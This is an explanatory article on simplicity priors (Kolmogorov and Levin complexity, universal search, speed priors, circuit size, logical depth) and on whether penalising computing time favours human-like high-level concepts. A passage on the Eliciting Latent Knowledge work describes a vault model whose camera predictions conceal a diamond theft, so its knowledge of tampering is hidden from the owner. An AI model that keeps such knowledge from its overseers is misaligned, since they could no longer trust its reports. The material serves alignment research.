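# Simplicity priors that count computing time, and whether they favour high-level concepts

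## What is a simplicity prior, and why does it matter which concepts it favours?

A prior is the credence a reasoner gives to each hypothesis before looking at the evidence. A simplicity prior gives more credence to simpler hypotheses. It puts numbers on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, so it needs a measure of simplicity. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program.

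The choice of simplicity prior affects which concepts the winning hypothesis uses, as well as how well it predicts. Two programs can predict the same data even if one's variables represent atoms and the other's represent people. Which program the prior favours matters to anyone who hopes to understand an AI system's model of the world by inspecting it.

### Programs as hypotheses

A universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A laptop with unlimited memory would be universal. General-purpose programming languages such as Python and LISP are universal in the same sense.

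Suppose the evidence is a string of bits, such as a digitised film. Any program that prints the string is a hypothesis about where it came from, and any further bits the program prints are its predictions. For the string 01010101, one hypothesis is "print 01 over and over" and another is "print 01010101, then print zeros for ever". Both fit the data, and their predictions first differ at the tenth bit.

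The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, however long that program takes to run. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives three examples, each a sequence of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a single-line loop can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program is almost certainly little more than a print command followed by all 10,000 bits. The third is also random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and this imbalance allows a shorter program. Shannon's formula gives a minimum of about 0.72 bits per symbol for such a source, or roughly 7,200 bits for the whole sequence.

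A string can look random and still be simple. The digits of π look random to most people, but a short program can compute as many of them as anyone wants. Most strings are incompressible, however, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. At most one string in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

K(x) can't be computed in general. No program can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, because some candidates never halt and no general test can identify them in advance. K(x) also ignores running time, so a 500-bit program that finishes in a millisecond and one that needs longer than the age of the universe count as equally simple.

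An obvious worry is that program length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Take LISP and Python, the pair that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses as an example, and suppose that the shortest Python program for x is 1,000 bits long. A LISP programmer can write a Python interpreter in LISP and attach the Python program to it. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, then the shortest LISP program for x is at most 101,000 bits long. The same trick works in the other direction. So for any two universal languages A and B,

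|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the languages but not on x.

A constant of 100,000 bits is negligible compared with a year of video, but for a short string the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Grünwald warns that with small samples the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. The constant also affects which concepts are favoured. A language with "person" as a built-in command makes hypotheses about people shorter, by up to the length of a definition of "person".

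### From lengths to probabilities

The Solomonoff prior turns program lengths into credences by giving each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length. One way to picture it is to feed a universal computer coin tosses in place of a program. The chance that the first 20 tosses spell out one particular 20-bit program is 2^−20, or about one in a million. The prior probability of a string x is then the chance that the computer prints x and stops:

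m(x) = Σ 2^−|p|.

Here |p| is the length of program p, and the sum runs over every program that outputs x. Each program must mark its own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the probabilities of all strings from adding up to more than 1.

When evidence arrives, the reasoner discards every program that contradicts it, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both fit the evidence, the shorter one has 2^10, or 1,024, times the credence of the longer. To predict the next bit, the reasoner compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print a 0 there with the total weight of those that print a 1.

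The coding theorem relates the Solomonoff prior to Kolmogorov complexity. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states it as K(x) = −log m(x), up to a constant, where m(x) is the probability the prior assigns to the string x. The shortest programs for a string therefore account for a sizeable share of its probability, so which concepts the prior favours depends largely on the internal structure of those programs.

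Real data are noisy, so a program that reproduces them exactly has to contain the noise. A two-part code separates the pattern from the noise by first describing a model H, then the data D given that model. The best model minimises the total length, L(H) + L(D|H). If H gives D a probability P(D|H), the second part takes −log₂ P(D|H) bits, so an outcome with a probability of one in eight takes three bits.

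For the lopsided sequence above, the model "each bit is a 1 with probability one fifth" might take 50 bits to write down. The data then take about 7,200 more, so the total is well below 10,000. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but misses many of the points, and each miss takes more bits to correct. A polynomial with enough terms goes through every point but takes many bits to describe. The shortest total usually comes from a fairly simple curve that fits well but not perfectly. Any concepts are in the part of the code that describes the model.

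### Cells and gliders

The mathematician John Conway invented a toy world in which the difference between kinds of model is easy to see. Gardner (1970) introduced it to the public in *The Game of Life, Part I*. The board is an infinite grid of square cells, each either filled or empty, with eight neighbours counting diagonals. At each tick, all cells update at once according to only two rules. A filled cell stays filled if it has two or three filled neighbours, and otherwise it empties. An empty cell fills if it has exactly three filled neighbours, and otherwise it stays empty.

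One pattern that Conway's group found is the glider. It has five filled cells: three in a row, a fourth directly above the right-hand one, and a fifth diagonally up and to the left of the fourth. After four ticks the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal, and in empty space this continues for ever. The cells themselves cannot move, and the rule includes nothing about gliders.

Suppose we want to predict where a lone glider on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells will be after 400 ticks. A micro-level model tracks the smallest parts of a system and applies their exact laws, so it runs the rule on every cell at every tick, for a total of 400 million updates. A macro-level model uses variables that summarise many small parts. In this case they are the glider's position, its heading and its stage in the four-tick cycle, and the model only has to add 100 to the column and 100 to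 the row.

The map from the full board to the summary is a coarse-graining. It usually loses information. For example, if the summary leaves out the stage of the cycle, several different boards get the same description. Temperature is also a coarse-graining, but far more states of the molecules in a cup of tea share the same temperature.

The macro-level model is much faster, but it is not shorter, because it needs a catalogue of the many shapes that recur on the board and a table of what happens when they collide. These shapes also include blocks, which stay still, and blinkers, which alternate between a horizontal and a vertical line of three cells.

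The R pentomino, a five-cell starting pattern, shows how much shorter a micro-level program can be than a high-level one. Conway followed the pattern for 460 ticks without seeing how it would end. Gardner reports that others later found it settles after 1,103 ticks, leaving six gliders moving outwards and 19 stationary objects of six kinds. To reproduce the whole run, a micro-level program needs only the rule, the five starting cells and the number 1,103. A program written in terms of gliders and blocks needs a catalogue of these objects, a table of their collisions and a long list of corrections for the stretches when nothing recognisable is on the board.

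### Models in unfamiliar terms

An ontology here is the set of variables or concepts a model uses to describe the world. Cells make up one ontology for the Game of Life, and gliders and blocks make up another. When an AI system's ontology differs from its users', the users may find it hard to extract the information the system contains, even if its predictions are excellent.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an automated vault that guards a diamond. A trained model takes in camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Some series of actions might let a thief steal the diamond while a doctored camera still shows it in place. A model that predicts the doctored footage correctly must carry some trace of the tampering in its internal variables, and the owner would want to learn about the tampering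 from them.

The owner thinks about where the diamond is, such as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The model might instead have a variable for every point in space that records what is there. Translating between these descriptions is easy, because a short loop over all the points finds the diamond. Translation gets harder as more layers come between the two descriptions. To get from the state of physical fields to the number of people in a room, a translator may have to work through atoms, molecules and solid bodies.

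An AI's model of the world could also be higher-level than a human's. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that makes long-range forecasts from alien principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. They think a clean physical mismatch, such as an AI that models atoms where people model solid objects, is useful to picture but not very likely. They are most concerned about a messy model whose variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones, and which people might not recognise as abstractions at all. The Alignment Research Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

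Some researchers hope that a preference for simplicity will largely be enough to favour high-level concepts. *Research Agenda*, an online essay from 2025, makes a strong version of this claim, that a well-organised hierarchy of abstractions is also the shortest lossless description of the universe. It argues that a good compressor never stores the same fact twice. Whatever many low-level parts have in common is moved into a single higher-level variable, which eventually produces variables for cells, organs, people and firms. The essay acknowledges that the best language for this description might be alien to us, so it proposes measuring length in a language that people can already read, such as Python. The shortest definition of any strange new concept should then be a chain of simple steps that a patient reader could follow.

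The R pentomino shows how a simplicity prior could fail to favour high-level concepts. Its film is full of repetition, with gliders crossing the board and blocks sitting still for hundreds of ticks. A compressor could use gliders and blocks to avoid storing anything twice, but the rule already generates every repetition, so naming the objects would only add length.

Our own universe may be similar. According to *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, a relatively short algorithm, made up of the physical laws plus information about historical noise, could have computed the universe's history so far. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data), also allow that much simpler programs than today's models might account for natural data by simulating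 basic physics. No line of code in such a program would refer to objects or agents. They would appear in what it computes, as gliders do.

The length of this program would depend on how the world began. A starting board with five cells filled in takes few bits to describe, but a random board of a million cells takes a million bits. *Computational and Biological Analogies for Understanding Fine-Tuned Parameters in Physics* (2010) likens physical laws to a short program and initial conditions to data that we do not know how to compress. The program would also have to pick out the small part of the simulation that a given camera records. So nobody can be sure that running exact laws from the start gives the shortest description of what an observer sees. It is still a serious candidate, and a prior based only on length does not penalise it for the computing time it needs.

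Finzi and colleagues think that running such a program would probably take more computation than any physically possible observer could carry out. This is the proposed reason why a real model of the world would differ from the shortest one. A system with limited computing time has to make its predictions with less computation, and variables like the glider's position offer a way to do that, though they make the program longer. Theorists have built this limit into simplicity priors in several ways, including Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length, and hard caps on the number of steps.

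Two questions remain. Does penalising computing time favour compact models of the world that describe objects and agents over ones that simulate its smallest parts? If so, are those objects and agents the ones people already think in terms of?

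## How can program length and running time be combined in one measure?

Levin complexity adds running time to program length on a logarithmic scale. It takes its name from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, and the definition is

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log₂ t).

The measure for x is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that output x, where |p| is the length of p in bits and t is the number of steps p takes to output x. Each doubling of the running time adds one bit, so a million steps add about 20 bits and a billion add about 30.

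Suppose two programs output the same string. Program A is 100 bits long and runs for 2^40 steps, or about a trillion. Program B is 130 bits long and runs for 2^5 steps, or 32. (B can finish in 32 steps only if the computer reads several bits of a program per step.) Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so A counts as simpler because it is shorter. Under Levin complexity, A scores 100 + 40 = 140 bits and B scores 130 + 5 = 135, so B counts as simpler.

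The 30 extra bits in B make it 2^35 times faster than A. Any speed-up of more than 2^30, or about a billion, would have given B the lower Levin cost. The Solomonoff prior gives A about a billion times the weight of B. A prior that weights each program by 2 to the minus its Levin cost, as one of the speed priors does, gives B 32 times the weight of A.

### Universal search

The logarithm comes from a method for finding programs. Levin (1973), in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, considered problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. The paper states without proof that every such problem has an algorithm that is as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and a modest additive term. In *Hardness of Search Problems*, an autobiographical web page, Levin recalls that Kolmogorov found this result too abstract and straightforward to publish, but agreed to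 support the submission if Levin also proved that several search problems are universal, meaning that every other search problem reduces to them. That part made the paper famous as one of the founding results on what are now called NP-complete problems.

Universal search can factor a number, for instance, by trying every program and checking each output by multiplication. Running the programs one after another fails because an early one may never halt, so universal search runs them in phases. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes these phases. In phase i, each program p of length at most i runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps, a 9-bit program for two and a 10-bit program for one. If no program has produced a solution, phase 11 starts them all again with twice as many steps each and adds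 the 11-bit programs, which run for one step.

A phase can't last very long. Since no program is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs is at most 1, a fact called the Kraft inequality. The steps in phase i therefore add up to

Σ 2^(i−|p|) = 2^i × Σ 2^−|p| ≤ 2^i,

and all the phases up to and including phase i take fewer than 2^(i+1) steps.

Now suppose that some program p solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It finishes in phase i if t is at most 2^(i−|p|). Taking logarithms turns this condition into

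|p| + log₂ t ≤ i.

The left-hand side is the program's Levin cost, so a program first finishes in the phase whose number is that cost, rounded up. The whole search up to that point takes fewer than 4 × 2^|p| × t steps. An extra bit of length halves a program's share of every phase, which delays it as much as doubling its running time would, so Levin complexity gives both changes the same weight.

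Program B finishes in phase 135. In that phase, program A runs for 2^35 steps, one thirty-second of what it needs, so it doesn't finish until phase 140. Universal search would find B first, but only after about 2^135 steps, which is more than any computer could ever carry out.

The factor of 2^|p| is constant in that it does not depend on the size of the problem. For a 100-bit factoring program, the slowdown is about 2^100 whether the number has ten digits or ten million. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, blames this huge constant for the method's limited use in practice. One of the two responses he describes is Marcus Hutter's 2002 algorithm, which searches through proofs that one program is equivalent to another and runs within a given time. It reduces the multiplying factor to 5, but adds a constant that grows exponentially with the length of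 the proof.

The other response, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, is for a machine to build on earlier solutions, as people do, by storing them and letting new programs refer to them by short names. If this shortens the required program by 20 bits, it cuts the search by a factor of about a million. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a general form of universal search in which any probability distribution P over programs can replace 2^−|p|, so that program p runs for up to 2^i × P(p) steps in phase i. A system that has learned useful building blocks can find programs that use them sooner by giving those programs more probability. This is a separate reason for a limited system to have reusable concepts, since they save time in finding a model even if the model runs no faster.

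The measure appears in Levin (1984), *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*. Levin uses natural logarithms for both length and time, so powers of e replace the powers of 2 used above. One algorithm can list every string with Kt(x) = n in about e^n steps, and Kt is the smallest measure with this property, up to a constant factor. Levin complexity is in effect the logarithm of the time a blind but well-organised search needs to find x.

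### Three ways to charge for time

Theorists also use a hard time budget. Time-bounded complexity, or K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. The budget t usually depends on the length of the string, for example n² steps for a string of n bits. Running time doesn't affect the measure as long as the program finishes within the budget. If the budget is 2^50 steps, both example programs qualify and A wins because it is shorter. If the budget is 2^30 steps, only B qualifies. If it is 16 steps, neither does.

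A third option is to add a fixed number of bits, c, for each step, which makes the total |p| + c × t. At one bit per step, the total is about 1.1 trillion bits for A and 162 for B. A has the lower total only if c is below about one bit for every 37 billion steps.

| Measure | Cost of A (bits) | Cost of B (bits) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity, K | 100 | 130 | A |
| Levin complexity, Kt | 140 | 135 | B |
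| Time-bounded complexity, budget 2^50 steps | 100 | 130 | A |
| Time-bounded complexity, budget 2^30 steps | excluded | 130 | B |
| Length plus one bit per step | about 1.1 trillion | 162 | B |

These methods allow very different amounts of computation. Every n-bit string has a program about n bits long that simply prints it. A shorter program can save at most n bits, so it scores better only if its extra running time adds less than n bits to the measure. Under Levin complexity, a slowdown by a factor of 2^n adds n bits. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* that measures of this kind therefore permit exponentially long computations. If each step adds one bit instead, a saving of n bits allows only n extra steps. The best program for a million-bit film could then take no more than about a million steps beyond those needed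 to print the film.

Simulating the lone glider in the Game of Life cell by cell takes 400 million updates, which add less than 29 bits to the simulation's Levin complexity. A macro-level model therefore has lower Levin complexity only if it needs fewer than 29 bits of additional code, which leaves little room for a catalogue of shapes. A limit of a million steps would rule out the simulation however short its program was.

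A heavy penalty on computing time can also eliminate concepts of every kind. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, an online essay about using such priors to make AI safer, warns that a strong enough speed penalty selects a lookup table of all the data. The table is fast because it only has to find the right entry, and it has no variables for cells or gliders. To favour macro-level models, the penalty has to be heavy enough to rule out the simulation but light enough that some computation still scores better than the table.

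Levin complexity has the advantage of not requiring a choice of time limit or penalty per step. It also depends less on the hardware. On a computer that runs 1,000 times slower, every program's score rises by about ten bits, so the ranking stays the same. A fixed time limit there would exclude programs that it used to allow, and a fixed penalty per step would make running time count 1,000 times as much relative to length. The essay considers the need to tune such settings a weakness of speed priors, because showing that a good setting exists is little help to someone who can't find it.

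### Circuit size and circuit depth

Another approach replaces programs with circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which turns one or two input bits into an output bit. The network has no loops, so signals pass through it once, from the inputs to the outputs. Circuit size is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path through the network, which measures how long the calculation takes if all the gates can work in parallel.

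A prior based on circuit size needs no separate penalty for length, because a small circuit always has a short description. As *Musings on the Speed Prior* puts it, the number of gates is already a kind of description length. To write down a circuit, one lists the type of each gate and the two wires that feed it. In a circuit of 1,000 gates, identifying a wire takes about ten bits and identifying a gate's type takes four, so the description takes about 24 bits per gate, or 24,000 bits in total.

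Infinitely many Turing machines, the simple idealised computers of complexity theory, halt within ten steps, because a machine can contain any number of instructions that it never reaches. If each machine's weight depended only on its running time, infinitely many of these machines would have the same weight, and the total would be infinite. A prior over Turing machines must therefore also give less weight to longer machines. By contrast, only finitely many circuits with a given number of inputs have 1,000 gates, so weights that fall fast enough with size add up to a finite total.

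Circuit size penalises running time much more heavily than the logarithm in Levin complexity does, because circuits have no loops. A program can use a few bits to repeat an instruction a trillion times, but a circuit needs a new set of gates for each repetition. Program A would unroll into about a trillion gates or more, and B into a few thousand at most. A circuit that predicts the glider by simulating the whole board needs 400 million copies of the rule, each with many gates. Adding 100 to the glider's column and 100 to its row takes about 100 gates. Even with a large catalogue of other shapes and collisions, the macro-level circuit could be far smaller.

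Circuit depth is different because gates that work in parallel don't add to it. A lookup table for every possible 30-bit input has about a billion rows. A circuit needs roughly a billion gates or more to store and select the answers, but it can find the right one in a few dozen layers, so a prior based on depth hardly penalises such a table. One reader, commenting on the essay, objects that the table still isn't the fastest circuit for every function. If the right answer is always the last bit of the input, for example, a single wire is faster. The same reader suggests counting the length of the wires too. In three-dimensional space, a signal that travels for time t can reach a volume proportional to t³, so a lookup in a table of n entries takes time proportional to at least the cube root of n. A prior that took such limits into account would discourage giant tables.

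### Logical depth

Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in the 1980s to measure how much computation went into producing a string. The logical depth of x at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. Suppose A is the shortest program for its string, and no program shorter than B, which has 130 bits, runs faster than A. The string's logical depth is then 2^40 steps at any significance level below 30 and drops to 2^5 steps at level 30.

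A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A string of a million coin tosses is almost certainly shallow too, because printing it directly is also quick. Deep strings have structure that takes a long time to produce from a short description. The R pentomino is a small-scale example. Its micro-level program is very short, but the computer must run all 1,103 ticks to reach the final board.

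Logical depth shows where a time penalty could change the winning hypothesis, although it is not itself a penalty and gives no reason to expect a shallow string more than a deep one with the same Kolmogorov complexity. A shallow string has a program that is both nearly the shortest and fast, so K and Kt tend to select similar programs for it. When a string is deep, all of its near-shortest programs are slow, and a time penalty may favour a longer one that takes a shortcut. A camera's film would be deep if its shortest program ran the exact laws of physics and every program of nearly the same length was slow. A time penalty could then push a model of the film away from simulating the smallest parts, provided that a good enough shortcut exists.

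### How hard are these measures to compute?

Levin complexity is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. Universal search can look for the string x, and the number of the phase in which a program first outputs x is Kt(x), rounded up. K(x) can't be computed this way, because a shorter program that is still running might later output x. Such a program can't lower Kt(x), because by the end of phase i, the length of any program still running plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is already more than i. If x has n bits, the search takes at most roughly n × 2^n steps, because by then it will have found the program that simply prints x. Time-bounded complexity is also computable, by running every program of up to about n bits for t steps.

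Both methods take exponential time, which makes them useless for a string of even a few hundred bits. Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved that an efficient algorithm for Kt is impossible, and in mid-October 2026 Goldberg, Hu and colleagues still described this as a longstanding open problem. Their paper proves that exponential time is needed to compute a related version of Levin complexity, in which programs can make guesses as long as every series of guesses either produces x or reports failure.

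The gap for ordinary Kt is surprising because so much evidence suggests that Kt is hard to compute. Eric Allender and co-authors showed in 2006 that a machine able to make lucky guesses and look up values of Kt could efficiently solve every problem solvable in exponential time, including some known to have no efficient algorithm.

Proving that time-bounded complexity is hard to compute would also prove that P and NP are different. The standard problem, described in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), is to decide whether some program of at most s bits outputs x within t steps. If t is a polynomial, anyone can check a proposed program efficiently by running it, so the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Showing that no efficient algorithm solves it would put it outside P, the class of problems that can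 be solved efficiently. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), the known hardness results apply only if the programs in the definition may run for longer than the algorithm trying to compute the measure, so they don't separate P from NP.

Time-bounded complexity is also closely tied to cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Private-key encryption and digital signatures need one-way functions, but nobody has proved that any exist. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded complexity is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial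 p, every efficient algorithm gets the answer wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The theorem holds for any polynomial time budget at least slightly larger than n.

One half of the proof builds a one-way function out of the measure. The function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ together with the output. Reversing it means finding an ℓ-bit program that produces a given string within t steps. Someone who could do this reliably could try ℓ = 1, then 2, then 3, and the first ℓ that worked would be the string's time-bounded complexity. So if that complexity is hard to compute, the function must be hard to reverse.

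The other half uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. A generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Yet the longer string has a short, fast program, consisting of the seed and the generator's code, while almost no truly random string does. An algorithm that always computed time-bounded complexity correctly could therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings. But an algorithm that made occasional mistakes might make them on exactly the generator's outputs, which are rare. Liu and Pass avoid this with a generator that adds only a few bits to the seed and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness, so the outputs aren't too rare.

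These results are about strings drawn uniformly at random. Very few such strings are compressible, so an estimate of n for every n-bit string is almost always close to correct, and the only difficulty is recognising the exceptions. Natural data such as films are exceptions, but not typical ones, so the theorem does not show how hard it is to find good programs for a film.

*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) describes similar results by Allender, Cheraghchi and colleagues for KT complexity, a measure that adds one bit to the program's length for each step needed to produce any single requested bit of the string. It also describes a theorem by Shuichi Hirahara that characterises one-way functions by the difficulty of the hardest cases instead of the average ones.

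Counting running time also breaks symmetry of information, a basic law of Kolmogorov complexity. Under this law, K(x, y) equals K(x) + K(y | x), up to a small logarithmic term, where K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. The order in which x and y are described therefore makes almost no difference. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues credit Detlef Ronneburger with a 2004 proof that the law fails for Levin complexity. The intuition comes from one-way functions, such as multiplying two primes. A description that starts with the primes needs little more to produce their product, but one that starts with the product must either spend time factoring it or use extra length to spell out one of the primes. When a measure counts time, the order in which a model introduces its variables can therefore affect the model's total complexity.

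AI systems proved many results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but they left these questions open. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a faster way to multiply matrices among the results that OpenAI released in early October, and remarks that none of them brings P versus NP closer to a solution. Later that month OpenAI published an AI system's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The hypothesis says roughly that no algorithm for 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, runs much faster than exponential time. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that refuting the hypothesis would not make P equal to NP. It would not rule out one-way functions either, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial.

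Some proofs about circuit size assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In July 2026, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* used the hypothesis to show that the size of the smallest circuit without NOT gates is hard to approximate. Nobody had yet proved that finding the smallest ordinary circuit is as hard as every other problem in NP.

Most theorists believe that one-way functions exist. If they are right, some strings have short, fast programs that no efficient learner can find. The same limit applies to prediction. Liu and Pass cite a 1990 theorem of Impagliazzo and Levin that one-way functions exist exactly when no efficient method can extrapolate the output of every efficient random process. An AI system with limited computing time therefore can't be relied on to find the program with the lowest Levin cost, or the shortest one within a budget. Its model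 of the world will be one that its training could reach, and what training can reach may depend on the concepts the system has already learned.

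## How well does a prior that penalises slow programs predict?

A speed prior predicts with all the programs that fit the data, giving less weight to those that run longer. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the first one in a 2000 report, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, and wrote a separate paper on it in 2002.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, motivates the prior by supposing that a computer generated everything we observe. The computer presumably had limited time, so it would seldom have produced data that take very long to compute. He therefore requires the total probability of all data that no method can compute within t steps to be at most proportional to 1/t.

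An algorithm can sample from this prior by tossing a coin. It first tosses the coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, it sets a limit of 2^i steps. It then runs a universal computer that starts with an empty program. Whenever the computer needs the next bit of its program, the algorithm tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the limit. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x.

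Each bit of a program makes the program less likely in two ways. The coin has to choose the right bit, which halves the probability. The initial limit also has to be twice as high to make up for the halving, and a limit twice as high is half as likely. A program of |p| bits that takes t steps therefore has a weight, up to a constant factor, of

2^(−2|p|) / t.

In 2016, Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that charges for length only once:

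2^(−|p|) / t.

This weight is 2 to the power of minus the program's Levin cost. Under both priors, the probability of x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. Prediction works as it does with the Solomonoff prior.

The two priors can rank programs differently. In the previous section's example, program A has 100 bits and runs for 2^40 steps, while program B has 130 bits and runs for 2^5 steps. The variant gives B 32 times the weight of A. Schmidhuber's prior gives A a weight of 2^−240 and B a weight of 2^−265, so A has 2^25 (about 34 million) times the weight of B.

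An extra bit of code is worthwhile under the variant if it makes the program more than twice as fast, and under Schmidhuber's prior if it makes the program more than four times as fast. The macro-level model of the lone glider is therefore favoured under Schmidhuber's prior if it needs fewer than 15 extra bits of code, compared with fewer than 29 under Levin complexity.

### What makes them speed priors

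Both priors give little weight to data that are slow to compute. Under the variant, the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. Every program p that prints such a string has a weight below 2^−|p|/t, and the Kraft inequality limits the sum of 2^−|p| to 1.

The prior therefore gives every infinite sequence probability zero, since printing n bits takes at least n steps. Schmidhuber accepts that if our universe's history is a sample from his prior, an infinite future has probability zero. Predictions can still be good, because they depend only on the programs' relative weights.

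The fastest programs also dominate in the long run. Suppose that program p prints the first n bits of a sequence within n steps, and that a group of slower programs each need at least n² steps. Under the variant, the slower programs have a total weight of at most 1/n², while p has a weight of at least 2^−|p|/n. The ratio of their total weight to p's is therefore at most 2^|p|/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

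However, if p has 100 bits, this argument guarantees nothing until the sequence has more than 2^100 bits. It also doesn't apply to competing programs that are slower by only a constant factor. Suppose the data record the glider's position at every tick. A simulation of the whole board updates a million cells per tick, while a macro-level model does a few additions. Both running times grow in proportion to the number of ticks, so the simulation's disadvantage under the variant is at most about 20 bits, no matter how long the record is.

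A reasoner with a speed prior also expects to discover little by computing for longer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study whether a learner that has found shorter and shorter descriptions of its data should expect to find more. They call the speed prior the most conservative of the priors they compare, because a learner using it treats its current compression as final. Such a learner would think it unlikely that its observations came from a short program with an enormous running time, such as an exact simulation of physics from the beginning of the universe.

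### A limit on prediction errors

Filan and colleagues proved that their variant predicts well on a broad class of sequences. At each step, a predictor guesses the next bit and then sees the true one. It incurs a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. An ideal predictor that knows the true probability distribution, μ, would have some expected total loss L over the first n bits. The predictor that uses the variant has an expected extra loss of at most

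2D + 2√(LD),

where D grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

The theorem assumes that some algorithm can compute μ's probability for any string in polynomial time, at least to within a constant factor. The data may be random as long as their probabilities are easy to compute. Nobody has to choose the polynomial in advance. Filan and colleagues contrast this with a 1989 method of Vladimir Vovk, which runs in polynomial time but requires the user to choose limits on running time and program size, so it can miss any pattern that takes more time or a longer program to predict.

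In the lopsided sequence from the first section, each bit is a 1 with probability one fifth. Over a million bits, the ideal predictor always guesses 0 and makes about 200,000 errors. If D is 80, the extra loss is at most 160 + 2√(200,000 × 80), or 8,160 errors. The theorem doesn't give a figure like 80, because the constants hidden in D depend on the distribution.

The limit is much tighter for a sequence with no randomness, because the ideal predictor makes no errors and the limit reduces to 2D. If a 100-bit program prints the first n bits in n² steps, then D is at most 100 × ln 2 + 2 × ln n. For a million bits, that makes D at most about 97, so a predictor using this prior makes fewer than 200 errors in the whole sequence.

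The proof shows that the prior never gives the data much less probability than μ does. It first turns μ into a decoder that assigns each string x an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is its probability, μ(x). The decoder reads its input as the binary digits of a number and prints x once those digits confine the number to x's interval. Likely strings have wide intervals, so they need few digits. The shortest input that produces x is at most two bits longer than −log₂ μ(x).

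The decoder is also fast. To print n bits, it has to compute about 2n probabilities, and each takes polynomial time. A universal computer can imitate the decoder with a fixed number of extra bits and a polynomial slowdown. The variant's probability for x, written S(x), therefore satisfies

S(x) ≥ c × μ(x) / (a polynomial in n),

where c depends on μ but not on x. (The full proof also lets the polynomial depend on −log μ(x), which makes no difference to the result.) D is the expected value of ln(μ(x)/S(x)), and the logarithm of a polynomial in n is proportional to log n. A general theorem about prediction with weighted mixtures of hypotheses then converts D into a limit on the loss. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* proves a theorem of this kind.

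Because the penalty is logarithmic, a polynomial running time divides the program's weight by only a polynomial. If each step added one bit instead, a program that took n steps would have its weight divided by 2^n. The proof would then yield nothing useful, because even a prior that treats every sequence as coin tosses, and so never learns anything, comes within a factor of 2^n of any μ.

### Random data and Schmidhuber's prior

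Schmidhuber's prior has a similar guarantee for sequences with no randomness. For the 100-bit program in the example, the limit rises from about 194 errors to about 333 because the program's length counts twice.

The proof gives no useful bound for random data. A program that reproduces a random sequence has to contain the noise, which takes about −log₂ μ(x) bits, and Schmidhuber's prior also counts those bits twice. The guaranteed probability is then μ(x)² divided by a polynomial, instead of μ(x) divided by a polynomial, so the upper bound on D grows in proportion to n. For the lopsided sequence, the upper bound on the extra loss is high enough to allow an error on every bit.

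The prior may still predict well even though this proof fails. Squaring the probabilities would turn true odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a 0 into odds of 16 to 1. A predictor with those odds would be overconfident, but it would still guess 0 every time, which is the best guess.
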